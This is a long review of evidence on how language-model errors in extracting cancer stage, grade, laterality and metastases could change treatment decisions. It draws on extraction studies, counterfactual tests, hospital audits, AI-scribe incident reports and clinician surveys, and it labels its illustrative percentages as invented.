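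Left-right errors are more common in reports than in operating theatres. *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies* found them in 120 of 10,000 X-ray reports (1.2%) from three hospital branches in Taiwan. The rate was 1.47% in reports that combined several examinations and 0.57% in other reports. A radiologist counted only clear contradictions, such as a fracture of the right shin on an X-ray of the left knee, so the true rate is probably higher. The study also cites cases in which surgeons removed a patient's only working kidney, a healthy testicle instead of the cancerous one, and the wrong limb.

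These were X-ray reports rather than cancer records, so 1.2% may not apply to cancer. Still, accurate extraction can't correct such errors. If the radiologist typed "left" for a tumour on the right, a model that returns "left" has copied the report correctly, and checking its answer against the report won't reveal the mistake.

### From an error rate to a changed decision

The examples show that one wrong value can change a treatment plan, but they do not show how often it would. Purely as an illustration, suppose a model extracts four fields and gets each one wrong 3% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all four are right is 0.97⁴, or 0.885, so 11.5% of records would contain at least one error.

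Two more probabilities are necessary: the chance that nobody catches the error, and the chance that the decision turns on the field that is wrong. If the first is 20% and the second 10%, the share of patients with a changed decision is:

0.115 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.0023, or 0.23%

In 10,000 records, about 1,150 would contain an error. If checking missed 20% of those errors, 230 records would still contain one, and if 10% of those errors changed a decision, 23 records would lead to a different decision. Without checking, 115 would. Both percentages are invented. Tests of human review give some idea of how many errors checking misses, and experiments on treatment recommendations give some idea of how many change a decision, but both will vary a great deal between hospitals.

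The 3% is also a round number, a little lower than the laterality error rates that Mallick and Roy measured in Kolkata and far lower than the 18% for M stage in the first LLM-AIx test. Some fields also matter more than others, so a proper estimate would need separate figures for each field and cancer.

If four fields are each wrong 3% of the time, between 3% and 12% of records will contain an error, whether or not the errors are independent. The share is 3% if the errors always occur together and 12% if no record has more than one. Errors probably occur together to some extent, because a model that picks the wrong tumour may take its stage, grade and side from the same paragraph. Fewer records would then be wrong, but a reviewer would find the errors harder to spot because the fields would agree with one another.

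Multiplying the three numbers also assumes that reviewers catch harmful errors as often as harmless ones. A surgeon is likely to notice "stage IV" on the record of a patient about to have curative surgery, but less likely to notice a Gleason score of 3+4 that should be 4+3, because 3+4 looks ordinary.

The chance that a treatment decision depends on one field is often well below 100%. In the Gleason table, for example, the reversal leaves the risk group unchanged when PSA is above 10. Doctors also weigh other factors. Cortinovis and colleagues followed 101 patients with stage II or III lung cancer at a hospital in Monza, Italy, and found that plans often changed because of the response to treatment, side effects, other illnesses or recovery from surgery. In such cases, a wrong stage may not have determined the treatment, or a later reassessment may have corrected its effect.

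### Where someone rechecks the record, and where nobody does

The main objection to all these examples is that surgeons and tumour boards don't base treatment on an extracted field. The Monza board meets weekly, with at least one medical oncologist, lung physician, thoracic surgeon, radiologist, radiation oncologist and pathologist present. It reviews the clinical stage, and if disagreement or uncertainty prevents a shared recommendation, it usually postpones the decision until it has more information. A radiologist with the scan open would see at once that the tumour is in the right lung. ASCO recommends multidisciplinary discussion of this kind before any patient with suspected stage III disease starts treatment.

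This objection is strong for major surgery, where several people look at the scans or the patient before anything irreversible happens. It is weaker when a decision keeps a patient from reaching the meeting. If a summary wrongly gives stage IV, a clinic might refer the patient directly for drug treatment, and the surgeon who would have questioned the stage would never see the scan. ASCO warns that nonsurgical doctors generally shouldn't decide alone to rule out surgery for stage III patients. A wrong label in a referral list could rule it out without any doctor making that decision.

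Even at a tumour board meeting, a summary can influence what people check. With little time per patient, the board may open the scan to judge whether a tumour can be removed but take the biopsy grade from the summary.

Copying a model's error into the patient's record removes the most useful evidence of the error, which is that the record contains no source for it. If a doctor pastes a model's summary containing an invented liver metastasis into a clinic letter, the next model or abstractor will find the metastasis there and extract it correctly. The value is then no longer a hallucination relative to the record, and a reviewer who searches for its source will find the letter. To discover that the metastasis never existed, someone would have to go back to the original scan report.

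In trial screening, staff would normally confirm the eligibility of patients whom a model puts forward, so they have a good chance of catching a false inclusion. Nobody has a reason to open the record of a patient whom the model has excluded. In a trial that used the definition of resectability by Dingemans and colleagues, the patient with the wrong side recorded would be excluded as N3 and would probably never hear about the trial. The screening that Balaji and colleagues suggest avoids part of this problem because it leaves the decision to a person.

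Research data usually have the least checking per patient. Cortinovis and colleagues took their data mainly from the tumour board's meeting records and went back to the medical records when something was missing or incomplete. That is reasonable for a study of how a board makes decisions, but it would not catch a wrong value that looked complete. If a model wrote the meeting summary, researchers using this method might look up a value it had omitted but would not check one it had replaced with a wrong value.

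Such errors can bias the survival estimates that doctors use for later patients, though they don't change the treatment of the patients in the dataset. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a study has 1,000 patients without metastases, 60% of whom survive five years, and 1,000 with metastases, 10% of whom survive that long.

| Error in the data | Five-year survival, labelled M0 | Five-year survival, labelled M1 |
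|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| 100 typical M1 patients labelled M0 | 55.5% | 10.0% |
| 100 typical M0 patients labelled M1 | 60.0% | 14.5% |
| 100 M1 patients with a better outlook (25% survive) labelled M0 | 56.8% | 8.3% |

Missed metastases make early disease look more dangerous than it is. Invented ones make metastatic disease look more survivable, so a researcher who compares a new drug for metastatic cancer with past patients could overestimate how well the past patients did. The last row is perhaps the most realistic for omissions, since a model is more likely to miss one small, doubtful deposit than widespread disease. Survival then appears worse in both the early and metastatic groups, although no patient's actual survival has changed.

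A larger sample leaves this bias in place but narrows the margin of error, which may make the wrong estimate look more trustworthy. Researchers can correct for the bias by checking a random sample of records and measuring how often each label is wrong, separately for patients with different outcomes if possible.

Correctly extracted stages can produce a similar distortion when the staging rules change. A T1 N2a lung cancer was stage IIIA under the eighth edition and is IIB under the ninth. *Contemporary Lung Cancer Nodal Staging and Therapeutic Decision-Making* notes that N2a patients generally do better than N2b patients, so moving them out of stage IIIA probably lowers the average survival of those who remain. The Monza patients' stages date from 2023 to 2025, and the team recorded each under the edition that applied at the time. A model could correctly copy "IIIA" from two of their records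 and still group patients with different extents of disease. The dataset needs a field for the TNM edition, or separate T, N and M values with N2 divided into N2a and N2b, so researchers can regroup patients under one set of rules.

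## Experiments that follow errors into treatment recommendations

The illustration in the last section assumed that 10% of the errors that get past checking would change a treatment decision. Researchers could measure that share directly by asking a model to recommend treatment, changing only the stage in the patient's record, and asking again. If the recommendation changes more often than it does when the record stays the same, the new stage must account for the difference.

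Only one of the studies below altered the stage like this, and it had five usable cases. None altered the grade or side. Most of the other evidence shows only that errors and poor recommendations occurred together. The errors may not have caused the poor recommendations, since a confusing record can lead a model both to misread the stage and to recommend the wrong treatment.

### GPT-4's reasoning errors and its recommendations

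The most detailed study of this association is *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes* (Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues, 2025), from the Mayo Clinic. It began with 40 notes from the CORAL dataset, half on breast cancer and half on pancreatic cancer. GPT-4 answered 15 extraction questions about each note, for 600 responses in total, and wrote out its reasoning each time. Annotators then looked for the first step that wasn't clinically valid.

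They divided the errors into two groups. In comprehension errors, GPT-4 misunderstood the question, repeated itself or invented information. Reasoning errors had six types, mostly named after the biases that psychologists describe in doctors:

| Type of reasoning error | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Factual error | A step relied on an incorrect fact |
| Anchoring bias | One piece of information got too much weight |
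| Chart context error | The layout of the note distorted the information |
| Confirmation bias | GPT-4 didn't check that the information suited the answer |
| Premature closure | The answer was appropriate but lacked enough evidence |
| Stark omission | GPT-4 ignored information that it needed |

GPT-4 made an error in 27.4% of the 600 responses. The error rate was highest for questions about how breast cancer patients first presented, at 35.1%, compared with 19.0% for the same questions about pancreatic cancer. Reasoning errors made up 96.7% of the errors. Confirmation bias was the most common type at 25.2%, followed by factual errors at 21.9% and chart context errors at 20.2%. Every other type, including hallucination, was below 10%.

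The team then took 24 notes on localised to metastatic prostate cancer and removed the doctor's assessment and plan. GPT-4 gave 822 responses to questions that required it to extract facts, interpret them or recommend what to do. Its error rate on the extraction questions was 27.1% for how the patient presented, 25.7% for tests and diagnosis, and 19.8% for treatment and outlook. After adjustment for other factors, GPT-4 was not significantly more likely to make errors on recommendation questions than on extraction questions.

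The study gives overall error rates of 27.4%, 23.1% and 19.7%. These are roughly consistent if 19.7% is the rate for the prostate notes and 23.1% is the rate for both sets combined. The counts are harder to reconcile, because 27.4% of 600 responses is 164, but the study counts 129 erroneous responses. The 27.4% may be an average of the two annotators' labels from before they settled their disagreements.

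Two blinded reviewers judged how 487 of the prostate responses, all of which made recommendations, would be likely to affect the patient. They scored each response from 1 (inaccurate and possibly harmful) to 5 (acceptable and in line with the doctor's own plan). They also compared each recommendation with the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a group of US cancer centres. Recommendations that contained a reasoning error scored significantly lower and departed from the guidelines more often. Confirmation bias, anchoring bias and stark omission were most strongly linked to the lowest score.

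This association doesn't show that an extraction error caused a bad recommendation. The reasoning and the recommendation were in the same response, so an annotator could count the step that produced a bad recommendation as the reasoning error. The difficulty of the case may also explain some of the association. Scores were worst for treatment questions and for metastatic cancer that no longer responded to hormone treatment, which is difficult for doctors too. Kenaston and colleagues never inserted a wrong stage or corrected one to see whether the recommendation changed. They also tested only GPT-4, which is more than three years old.

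To try to automate the error labelling, they asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the responses about breast and pancreatic cancer. The models correctly recognized 87–95% of the error-free responses but gave the right label to only 25–35% of the 120 faulty ones. Asking about each type of error separately raised Claude's figure from 26% to 44%, while the other two stayed below 30%. None of the models was reliable enough for a hospital to use to catch the three error types most strongly linked to harm.

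### Wrong stages and good treatment answers

A much larger study covers newer models and separates staging from treatment. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, used records from two hospitals in Guangzhou for 405 patients with nasopharyngeal cancer, which starts behind the nose. They divided care into six phases and tested 30 models at 941 decision points, giving each model only the information available at that point.

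Another language model scored every response against criteria written for that patient. It recorded an omission if the response didn't substantively address something required, and an error if the response explicitly conflicted with the evidence or the criterion. It agreed with each of three doctors on about 80% of ratings, and the doctors agreed with one another on 84%. These are the rates for clinical decisions, with all 30 models combined:

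| Phase | Omissions | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Work-up | 33.4% | 0.3% |
| Diagnosis | 11.3% | 15.4% |
| Staging | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| Treatment | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| Side effects | 16.6% | 7.1% |
| Follow-up | 30.4% | 1.0% |

In work-up, the models omitted tests the patient needed, such as hepatitis B screening, but rarely recommended a wrong one. In staging, they nearly always gave an answer, and it was often wrong. The best models did better than average, but their staging error rates were still 29.4% for GPT-5.1 and 27.9% for Gemini 3.1.

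These percentages are shares of criteria, not patients, so GPT-5.1 did not necessarily stage 29.4% of patients wrongly. The staging criteria covered T, N, M and the overall stage, so one wrong N could also make the overall stage wrong and count twice. The models also had to work out the stage from scans and examinations rather than copy it. In staging, GPT-5.1 scored 90.0 out of 100 for finding and using the relevant evidence but only 54.2 for the resulting decisions. Typical mistakes were misjudging where the tumour had invaded, counting harmless-looking nodes as metastatic and applying the wrong grouping rule. More detailed instructions didn't help much. When the prompt asked for T, N, M and the evidence for each, the decision score stayed the same in 62% of staging tests and fell in 20%.

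GPT-5.1 nevertheless scored 94.3 for its treatment decisions. Zhang and colleagues tested each phase separately, so GPT-5.1 didn't have to plan treatment from the stage it had worked out, and the records from just before treatment may well have included the doctors' stage. The score therefore doesn't show that staging errors do little harm.

In *ChatGPT versus DeepSeek in head and neck cancer staging and treatment planning*, both answers concerned the same 50 scenarios:

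| | ChatGPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong stage | 20 | 19 |
| Treatment fully correct | 31 | 40 |
| Treatment partly correct | 19 | 10 |
| Treatment incorrect | 0 | 0 |

DeepSeek got the stage wrong in 19 scenarios, but its treatment answer was less than fully correct in only 10. It must therefore have given a fully correct treatment alongside a wrong stage in at least nine scenarios. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT must have done so in at least one.

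A wrong stage evidently doesn't always lead to a wrong treatment recommendation. Neighbouring stages often have the same treatment, and a model given the whole scenario may choose a treatment from the description without using the stage it assigned. Software that receives only a stage field can't do that, so it would probably be more vulnerable to the same mistake.

Some researchers instead use treatment rules to estimate the effect of each staging error. *Augmenting Large Language Model With Prompt Engineering and Supervised Fine-Tuning* describes three categories of staging error for lung cancer. A major error substantially changes the treatment strategy, for example from curing the cancer to relieving symptoms. A moderate error may change a later therapy, and a minor error makes no practical difference. The categories are based on expert judgment, and the study did not test whether the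 errors actually change the recommendation.

### Systems that use extracted facts to choose treatment

Errors are easiest to follow in a system that extracts the stage in one step and uses it to choose treatment in the next. Park, Ok and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Models with Deep Learning for Breast Cancer Treatment*, built such a system from records at Pusan National University Hospital in South Korea. Llama 3 8B extracted the TNM stage, tumour size and receptor status from pathology reports. A second model combined these with other hospital data to predict which of 16 treatment combinations each patient had received. The best versions had an average F1 of about 0.88.

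This result can't show how extraction errors affect treatment predictions, because Park and colleagues removed the cases in which they had found such errors. They checked only a subset of the reports, so an unknown number of other errors stayed in the data. They describe the removed cases as few but give no count. The cohort fell from 5,154 to 5,015 patients, though excluding stage IV disease may account for part of that drop.

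The removed cases were the most useful for studying how extraction errors affect treatment predictions. The team could have run the treatment model on each of them twice, with the extracted stage and then with the correct one, and counted how often the prediction changed. It might not have changed often, because only 8 of the 9,354 input features came from the pathology reports, while 4,331 described drugs. If the drug features included the patients' cancer drugs, the model could have identified the treatment with little help from the stage.

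As in the retrospective studies of extraction, no patient's care depended on the output, because doctors had already chosen the treatments the model was predicting.

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) comes closer to tracing an error. It describes MedDEx, which records key facts, computes the stage from them and then selects treatment to follow surgery. Because the system saves the result of each step, a reader can find where a plan went wrong. In one case study, a rival system read a positive lymph node as absent and therefore followed the wrong branch of the treatment rules, the one for node-negative cases. A single case doesn't show how often this happens.

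The study also scores treatment selection both on its own and as the last step of the full process. If the separate test starts from correct facts, the difference between the two scores is a reasonable estimate of how much earlier errors lower the treatment score. The published scores come from a version that fills in default values for missing facts, as the prostate staging program did with M0, so omissions may account for some of the difference.

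In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, doctors on a hospital's tumour board found similar mistakes in recommendations from two small models. They reported factual errors for four patients with each model. The errors often concerned treatment after surgery, with some recommendations for too much and others for too little. One model mistook a tissue sample taken during an endoscopy for an R1 resection, an operation that leaves microscopic cancer at the edge. A patient often needs further treatment after an R1 resection, so this misreading could plausibly lead to overtreatment. Confirming the cause would require correcting the fact and asking the model again.

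### False details planted in a case

Several teams have deliberately put false information into a case. The best-known result comes from Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), who found that models accept it up to 82% of the time (*Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*). They wrote 300 patient scenarios, each with one made-up test, sign or disease, such as a blood test called "serum neurostatin" or a "cardiac spiral sign" (HealthDay, *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*).

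The team gave the scenarios to six models and counted how often they elaborated on the false detail. In one case, a model described the nonexistent "Helkand Disease" as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea. The rates ranged from 50% to 82% and averaged 66%. A one-line warning that some of the information might be inaccurate lowered the average to 44%, and lowered the rate for GPT-4o, the best performer, from 53% to 23%. Reducing the randomness of the models' output made no significant difference.

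In Omar, Agbareia and colleagues' *New Model, Old Risks?* (2025), GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the false detail in 65% of runs, more than GPT-4o did. But the warning worked much better on GPT-5, cutting its rate to 7.67%.

These figures don't transfer easily to cancer stage. A model can recognize that "cardiac spiral sign" isn't a medical term, and a warning probably encourages it to check. But "N3" is a valid value even when it is wrong for the patient, so the error is harder to detect, even with a warning. Models might therefore accept a wrong stage more often than a fake disease. The scenarios also measured whether a model accepted the false detail, which may not affect treatment. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such experiments, classed this one as unlike real-world use because the misinformation was intentional.

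A later study used more realistic documents. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, it tested nine models with more than a million prompts and found that they can repeat false medical claims in realistic hospital notes. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of the same work, adds that larger models were generally less susceptible, with some exceptions. However, repeating a false medical claim is different from repeating a false fact about one patient.

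The planted errors in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) are closer to extraction errors. The researchers added AI-written notes with unsupported diagnoses to MIMIC-III, a collection of older US intensive care records, and had a language model summarise the result. Some of the diagnoses passed into the summaries despite their cautious wording in the notes, and the usual measures of summary quality didn't reflect the problem. A clinician reviewed 24 pairs and, in 22 of them, agreed with the study's label for whether the diagnosis had carried over.

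The same clinician thought that only 14 of the 24 planted diagnoses were unsupported by the record. The researchers had chosen the diagnoses using billing codes, which can miss clinical detail. Even so, the experiment tests one step in the chain, in which a model's error enters a note and reappears in another model's summary. The researchers didn't ask for a treatment recommendation based on the summaries.

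### Changing a fact and asking again

Turk (2026), in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, asked six models for treatment recommendations on 224 tumour board cases, before and after changing a fact. Turk decided in advance how the recommendations should respond to each type of change. For example, if the record of a breast cancer changed from HER2-positive to HER2-negative, the model should drop trastuzumab and other drugs that target HER2. A model scored 1 for making the expected change, 0 for making no change, and 0.5 for a partial response, such as mentioning the new fact but keeping the same advice.

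| Fact changed | Edited cases | Lowest model average | Highest model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier treatment had failed | 269 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Biomarker result reversed | 129 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Biomarker result deleted | 80 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Surgery added or deleted | 306 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Stage changed | 5 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Turk treats a high score as good, because a recommendation should change when the patient's situation does. But a model that changes its recommendation whenever the stage changes will also do so when the stage was extracted incorrectly, which could harm the patient. Five of the six models scored at least 0.80 on the stage changes, which suggests that a wrong stage could often alter their advice. The sixth, gpt-5.4, scored 0.30. Because there were only five cases, Turk draws no conclusion from these scores, and they can't supply the missing 10%.

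The edits were often faulty, so the low scores for surgery don't clearly show that models ignore important facts. Turk used a program that searched for set phrases, which could delete an operation from the list of procedures but leave "post-op" in a clinic note. Three medical professionals reviewed 49 of the surgery results, and at least one called the case medically incoherent in 29. Some edits added curative surgery to the record of a patient with metastatic cancer. A model that kept its original advice because of the contradiction scored 0. Scores were also low for the 20 coherent results, but that is a small number to divide among six models.

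When one extracted field is wrong, a doctor would want the treatment advice to stay the same. A model that also has the full record may find enough contrary evidence to disregard the error. The cases in this test had a median length of about 80,000 characters, so they held plenty of other evidence. A model that receives only a short summary is much less likely to detect the error.

Turk repeated the surgery test with models that looked up one section of the record at a time. Five of the six became more responsive, by 2.5 to 20.3 percentage points, but the best averaged only 0.27. How a system retrieves the record may therefore affect how much a wrong value influences its recommendations.

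A test of this kind also needs to account for changes in the model's answer that the edited fact didn't cause. *Compared to What?* (2026) reports that changing the patient's gender in 919 medical exam cases changed the model's answer about 15% of the time. Rewording a single sentence changed the answer almost as often, so the 15% figure alone is not good evidence of bias. Turk's method partly avoids this problem, since random variation is unlikely to remove every HER2 drug and nothing else. Another option is to repeat each case many times. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) ran every case 20 times without a clinician's advice, with good advice and with poor advice.

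Suppose a researcher changes Gleason 3+4 to 4+3 throughout 200 prostate cancer records, and the treatment recommendation changes in 50 of them. If harmless rewording of the same records changes 20 recommendations, the wrong grade accounts for about 30 of the 50, an estimated effect of 15% rather than 25%. The estimate would be more useful if the researcher used errors that a model had actually made, because those may be concentrated in records where the correct value is hard to find and a second model would have trouble noticing the mistake.

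## Evidence from systems in use: audits, incident reports and surveys

Experiments on treatment recommendations use the records of patients whose doctors have already chosen the treatment, so they cannot show what errors do in practice. That requires studying the systems hospitals use, and very few studies have done so for cancer. A review of 226 studies on processing cancer text, published up to March 2024, found none that measured effects in clinical practice.

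The newer evidence comes mostly from general tools, such as programs that summarise a patient's record or write up a consultation. False statements from these tools get into medical records, and at least one probably affected a patient's care. But none of the evidence below documents a cancer patient's treatment changing because a model extracted the wrong stage, grade, metastatic site or side.

### An audit of record summaries at Mount Sinai

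Bodanki, Capone and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, audited Epic IP Insights, a generative tool in the hospitals' record software. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises their August 2026 preprint. The tool generated 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters and used only 5.8% of the available notes on average.

The team built a second AI system to count false statements by splitting each summary into single statements and flagging the hallucinations. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on five more, where it agreed with physicians on about 286 of 295 statements (96.95%). In the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements, or about seven per summary.

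Five summaries are a small sample for validating a detector. If it is wrong about 3% of statements and all its mistakes go in the same direction, the true rate is between 9% and 15%. The uncertainty is larger than that range suggests, because five summaries can't represent all the patients in seven hospitals.

The 11.79% is also about 70 times the rate in van Koevorden and colleagues' head and neck cancer study, but that study defined hallucination more narrowly and its model filled in set categories. The Mount Sinai tool wrote free text, and a program counted its hallucinations. The 11.79% covers clinical statements of every kind, so it is weak evidence of how often the tool would get a cancer's stage or grade wrong.

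Yesil Science calls the use of 5.8% of the notes cherry-picking, which seems too harsh because hospital notes repeat one another and a summary of the current stay may need only the latest few. The limitation is more serious for cancer, where the only report that gives the grade may be two years old. For a patient with 200 notes, 5.8% is about 12. Fuchs and colleagues kept about three times as many for registry work. The hallucination rate doesn't reflect information missed because the notes containing it were left out.

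The team also had the tool write 385 summaries a second time. Only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. The two versions in a pair may both be accurate but include different facts. Even so, a doctor who has checked one version can't assume the next will be correct.

Some smaller evaluations of similar tools were more favourable. Stanford University (2026) reports that a pilot in one hospital unit found AI-written discharge summaries safe, with rare errors, though Stanford researchers had developed the tool. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, physicians gave positive feedback on 133 summaries of real patients' records and negative feedback on 75. Their comments mentioned length and formatting as well as missing information and hallucinations, so the 36% of ratings that were negative isn't an error rate.

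A positive rating shows only that the physician noticed no serious problem. In a pilot at NYU Langone, residents edited AI drafts less than physician-written ones, although senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts (Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*).

### HARMON-E and the meaning of a 94% approval rate

The closest evidence on cancer fields comes from a system that prepares research data. *HARMON-E* (Gupta, Pramanik and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system extracts 103 fields from the records of patients with melanoma, a skin cancer. The system searches each record for relevant passages, and a language model turns these into values. An ordinary program then merges duplicates and settles conflicts by simple rules, such as keeping the most recent value.

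The team tested the system on records from 1,125 patients and compared its output with values that trained abstractors had already recorded. Without the merging program, precision across all types of information fell from 94% to 82%, while recall fell by less than two percentage points. The program therefore helped mainly by removing wrong or surplus values.

| Type of information | Precision | Recall |
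|---|---|---|
| Staging | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Distant metastasis | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The system found most of the staging information but got about one in eight of its staging values wrong. It missed almost a fifth of distant metastases but invented none.

Abstractors then reviewed 13,609 values in the software they would use to prepare the data. They approved 94.1% unchanged, corrected 1.7% and added the other 4.2%, which the system had missed. Of the roughly 13,000 values that the system returned, they approved 98.2% unchanged. The review covered diagnosis, staging, surgery, radiation and medication but not distant metastasis, so neither approval rate accounts for metastases that the system missed.

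Approval is not the same as accuracy. A reviewer may leave a value unchanged because it is right or because the reviewer didn't notice that it was wrong. The abstractors corrected about 1.8% of the returned values, and the true error rate depends on how many of the wrong values they caught:

| Share of wrong values that reviewers catch | True error rate among returned values |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.8% |
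| 50% | 3.5% |
| 25% | 7.1% |

An approval rate can overstate a system's accuracy, because a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would produce a rate of 100%. It can also understate accuracy when reviewers reword values that were already correct.

The HARMON-E software showed abstractors each value next to the source note, with the supporting passage highlighted. This makes it easy to spot a value that doesn't match the passage. Highlighting helps much less if the model has chosen the wrong passage, for example a provisional stage from before surgery, because the value and the highlighted text will agree. A missing value has no highlighted text, and the abstractor would have to search a record that averages 180 documents to find it. The true share of missing values is therefore probably higher than 4.2%.

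The 50 patients in the review were those for whom the system and the earlier abstractors disagreed most. The abstractors who reviewed the system's answers nevertheless approved nearly all of them. Many of the earlier values may have been wrong, as some of the registry labels at Emory were, or the reviewers may have accepted values they wouldn't have entered themselves. Gupta and colleagues could have distinguished these explanations by asking other abstractors to fill in the same fields without seeing the system's answers. An outside team would be best placed to do this, because several of the researchers work for Triomics, which built HARMON-E.

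Hospitals are already buying software for this kind of work. *Fairview Health Services Selects Layer Health to Automate Enterprise Clinical Registry Abstraction* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the US hospital group will use the company's software for stroke, cancer and heart registries. The announcement cites time savings of more than 70%. Like a high approval rate, a large time saving could mean that the extracted values are good or that people are checking them less carefully.

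### Surveys of clinicians

In a survey of 70 clinicians about medical hallucinations, 91.8% said they had encountered one. The sample was small and self-selected, and people who have had trouble with AI are probably more likely to respond. Some respondents probably skipped the question, since 91.8% doesn't match a whole number of people out of 70 (64 would be 91.4% and 65 would be 92.9%).

A bigger problem is that the figure depends on how much the clinicians used AI. If 1% of outputs contain a hallucination, someone who reads 250 of them has a 92% chance of seeing at least one. If 10% do, reading 24 gives the same chance. The survey therefore can't distinguish a fairly reliable tool in heavy use from an unreliable one in light use. It also misses every hallucination the clinicians didn't recognise.

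In the Mount Sinai team's survey about one particular tool, 97.8% of clinicians found it easy to use, and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on its output with little verification. The second figure is high for a tool with about seven flagged statements per summary, though some of those statements may have been trivial.

### False statements that reached patients' records

The clearest case of a hallucination affecting care comes from a family doctor's practice in London. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his twenties who was invited to diabetic eye screening although he had never had diabetes. The practice used an AI tool called Annie, which extracts information from incoming documents and suggests codes and a summary to staff.

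The man had recently been to hospital with tonsillitis. Annie's summary didn't mention this and instead listed likely angina and type 2 diabetes, along with drugs and doses. It gave the source as a "Health Hospital" in "Health City". A member of staff noticed the mistakes and began to correct them, but was distracted and saved the original version. The error was discovered when a nurse questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test.

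The screening invitation presumably resulted from the false entry, though Nolan doesn't establish this. The consequences were minor, but the case shows that a reviewer can recognise a hallucination and still fail to keep it out of the record.

Many other reports concern AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note or letter. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a warning from Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. One patient's test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a certain kind of nerve damage. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient heard that the damage was present. The same error would turn "no liver metastasis" into "liver metastasis". Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. Scribes work from speech, so some of their errors come from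 mishearing and wouldn't arise when a model reads a written report.

Cockburn (2026), in *Error by AI scribe during medical appointment leaves patient devastated*, describes an Australian case in more detail. Rebecca Green had kidney stone surgery in March 2026 and later read the letter her urologist had sent to her family doctor. According to the letter, she took small doses of psychedelic mushrooms, which might explain earlier bleeding around her kidneys. Green said she had never taken them. The urologist apologised and corrected the letter. The AI scribe is the likely source of the claim, but the urologist couldn't determine how it had got there, beyond an apparent error in "dictation or transcription".

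The letter came after the operation, so the false claim can't have affected the surgery. But it could have affected later care, because it offered an explanation for real bleeding, and a doctor who accepted that explanation might not have looked for another cause.

*Off the Record*, a paper on AI scribes by the Australian advocacy group Digital Rights Watch, quotes one doctor's comment about a laterality error: "Wrong side recorded by scribe for the breast cancer." It is unclear from the comment whether the doctor corrected the note or whether anyone acted on it. According to AusDoc's *Doctors using AI scribes say hallucinations are ‘frequent’*, such comments came from a webinar where doctors described errors. Avant, an organisation that provides doctors with legal protection, held the webinar and published a selection of the comments.

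Cockburn also mentions the breast cancer error, as does a section heading in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026). All these accounts go back to one anonymous comment, so they are not evidence that several patients were affected.

Mistakes about the side of the body may still be fairly common. Sean Stevens, a family doctor in Perth, told Cockburn that they are the "classic" scribe error. He said he now makes about one correction in every three or four transcripts, compared with several in each transcript three years ago. Stevens advises one of the largest scribe companies, so he has reason to stress the improvement but little reason to exaggerate the errors.

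### Why a harmful error could go unreported

None of these reports describes a wrong cancer stage, grade, metastatic site or side that reached treatment. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because such a case might be in an incident database, a regulator's files or a court record without having appeared in the news.

Patients discovered many of the known errors because the errors concerned things they knew about themselves. The man in London knew he didn't have diabetes, and Green knew she hadn't taken mushrooms. A woman with breast cancer knows which breast is affected, which may be why the one cancer example concerns side. Far fewer patients could tell that their Gleason score should be 4+3 rather than 3+4, or that their lung cancer is stage IIB rather than IIIB.

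Omissions are even harder to notice, because they give the patient no false statement to object to. Digital Rights Watch cites a study of AI scribes in which omissions made up 83.8% of the errors, while hallucinations and other inaccuracies were rarer but more often clinically serious. Collections of incidents consist largely of invented or altered facts, so they probably give a distorted picture of which errors are most common.

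The patient's outcome may not reveal the error either. A surgeon who removes the wrong kidney will usually find out when a pathologist examines it. But if a wrong stage leads a lung cancer patient to receive chemoradiation instead of surgery and the cancer returns, the recurrence doesn't show that the stage was wrong, because lung cancer often returns after correct treatment too.

Even if someone discovers the mistake, it may be hard to show that a model caused it. Green's urologist couldn't trace the false claim in a letter from her own clinic. A cancer stage may pass through several notes and summaries before anyone questions it, and by then the model's original output may no longer exist. Staff may also attribute the error to a person. An NHS representative called the London case a "one-off case of human error" because a member of staff had saved the wrong version. That description is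 accurate, but an incident database that records only the final mistake would not show the hallucination.

ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, now lets healthcare providers report AI-related risks through its network (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). These reports can reveal unexpected kinds of error, but like the Joint Commission's voluntary reports of wrong surgeries, they can't provide an error rate.

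A rough calculation shows that the lack of reports is weak evidence for a lack of errors. In the earlier illustration, which used invented percentages, 23 in every 10,000 records led to a different treatment decision despite checking. A hospital with 2,000 new cancer patients a year would have about five such cases annually. If staff recognised and reported one in 20, the hospital would file a report about once every four years. In any single year, it would probably file none, the same as a hospital with no such errors.

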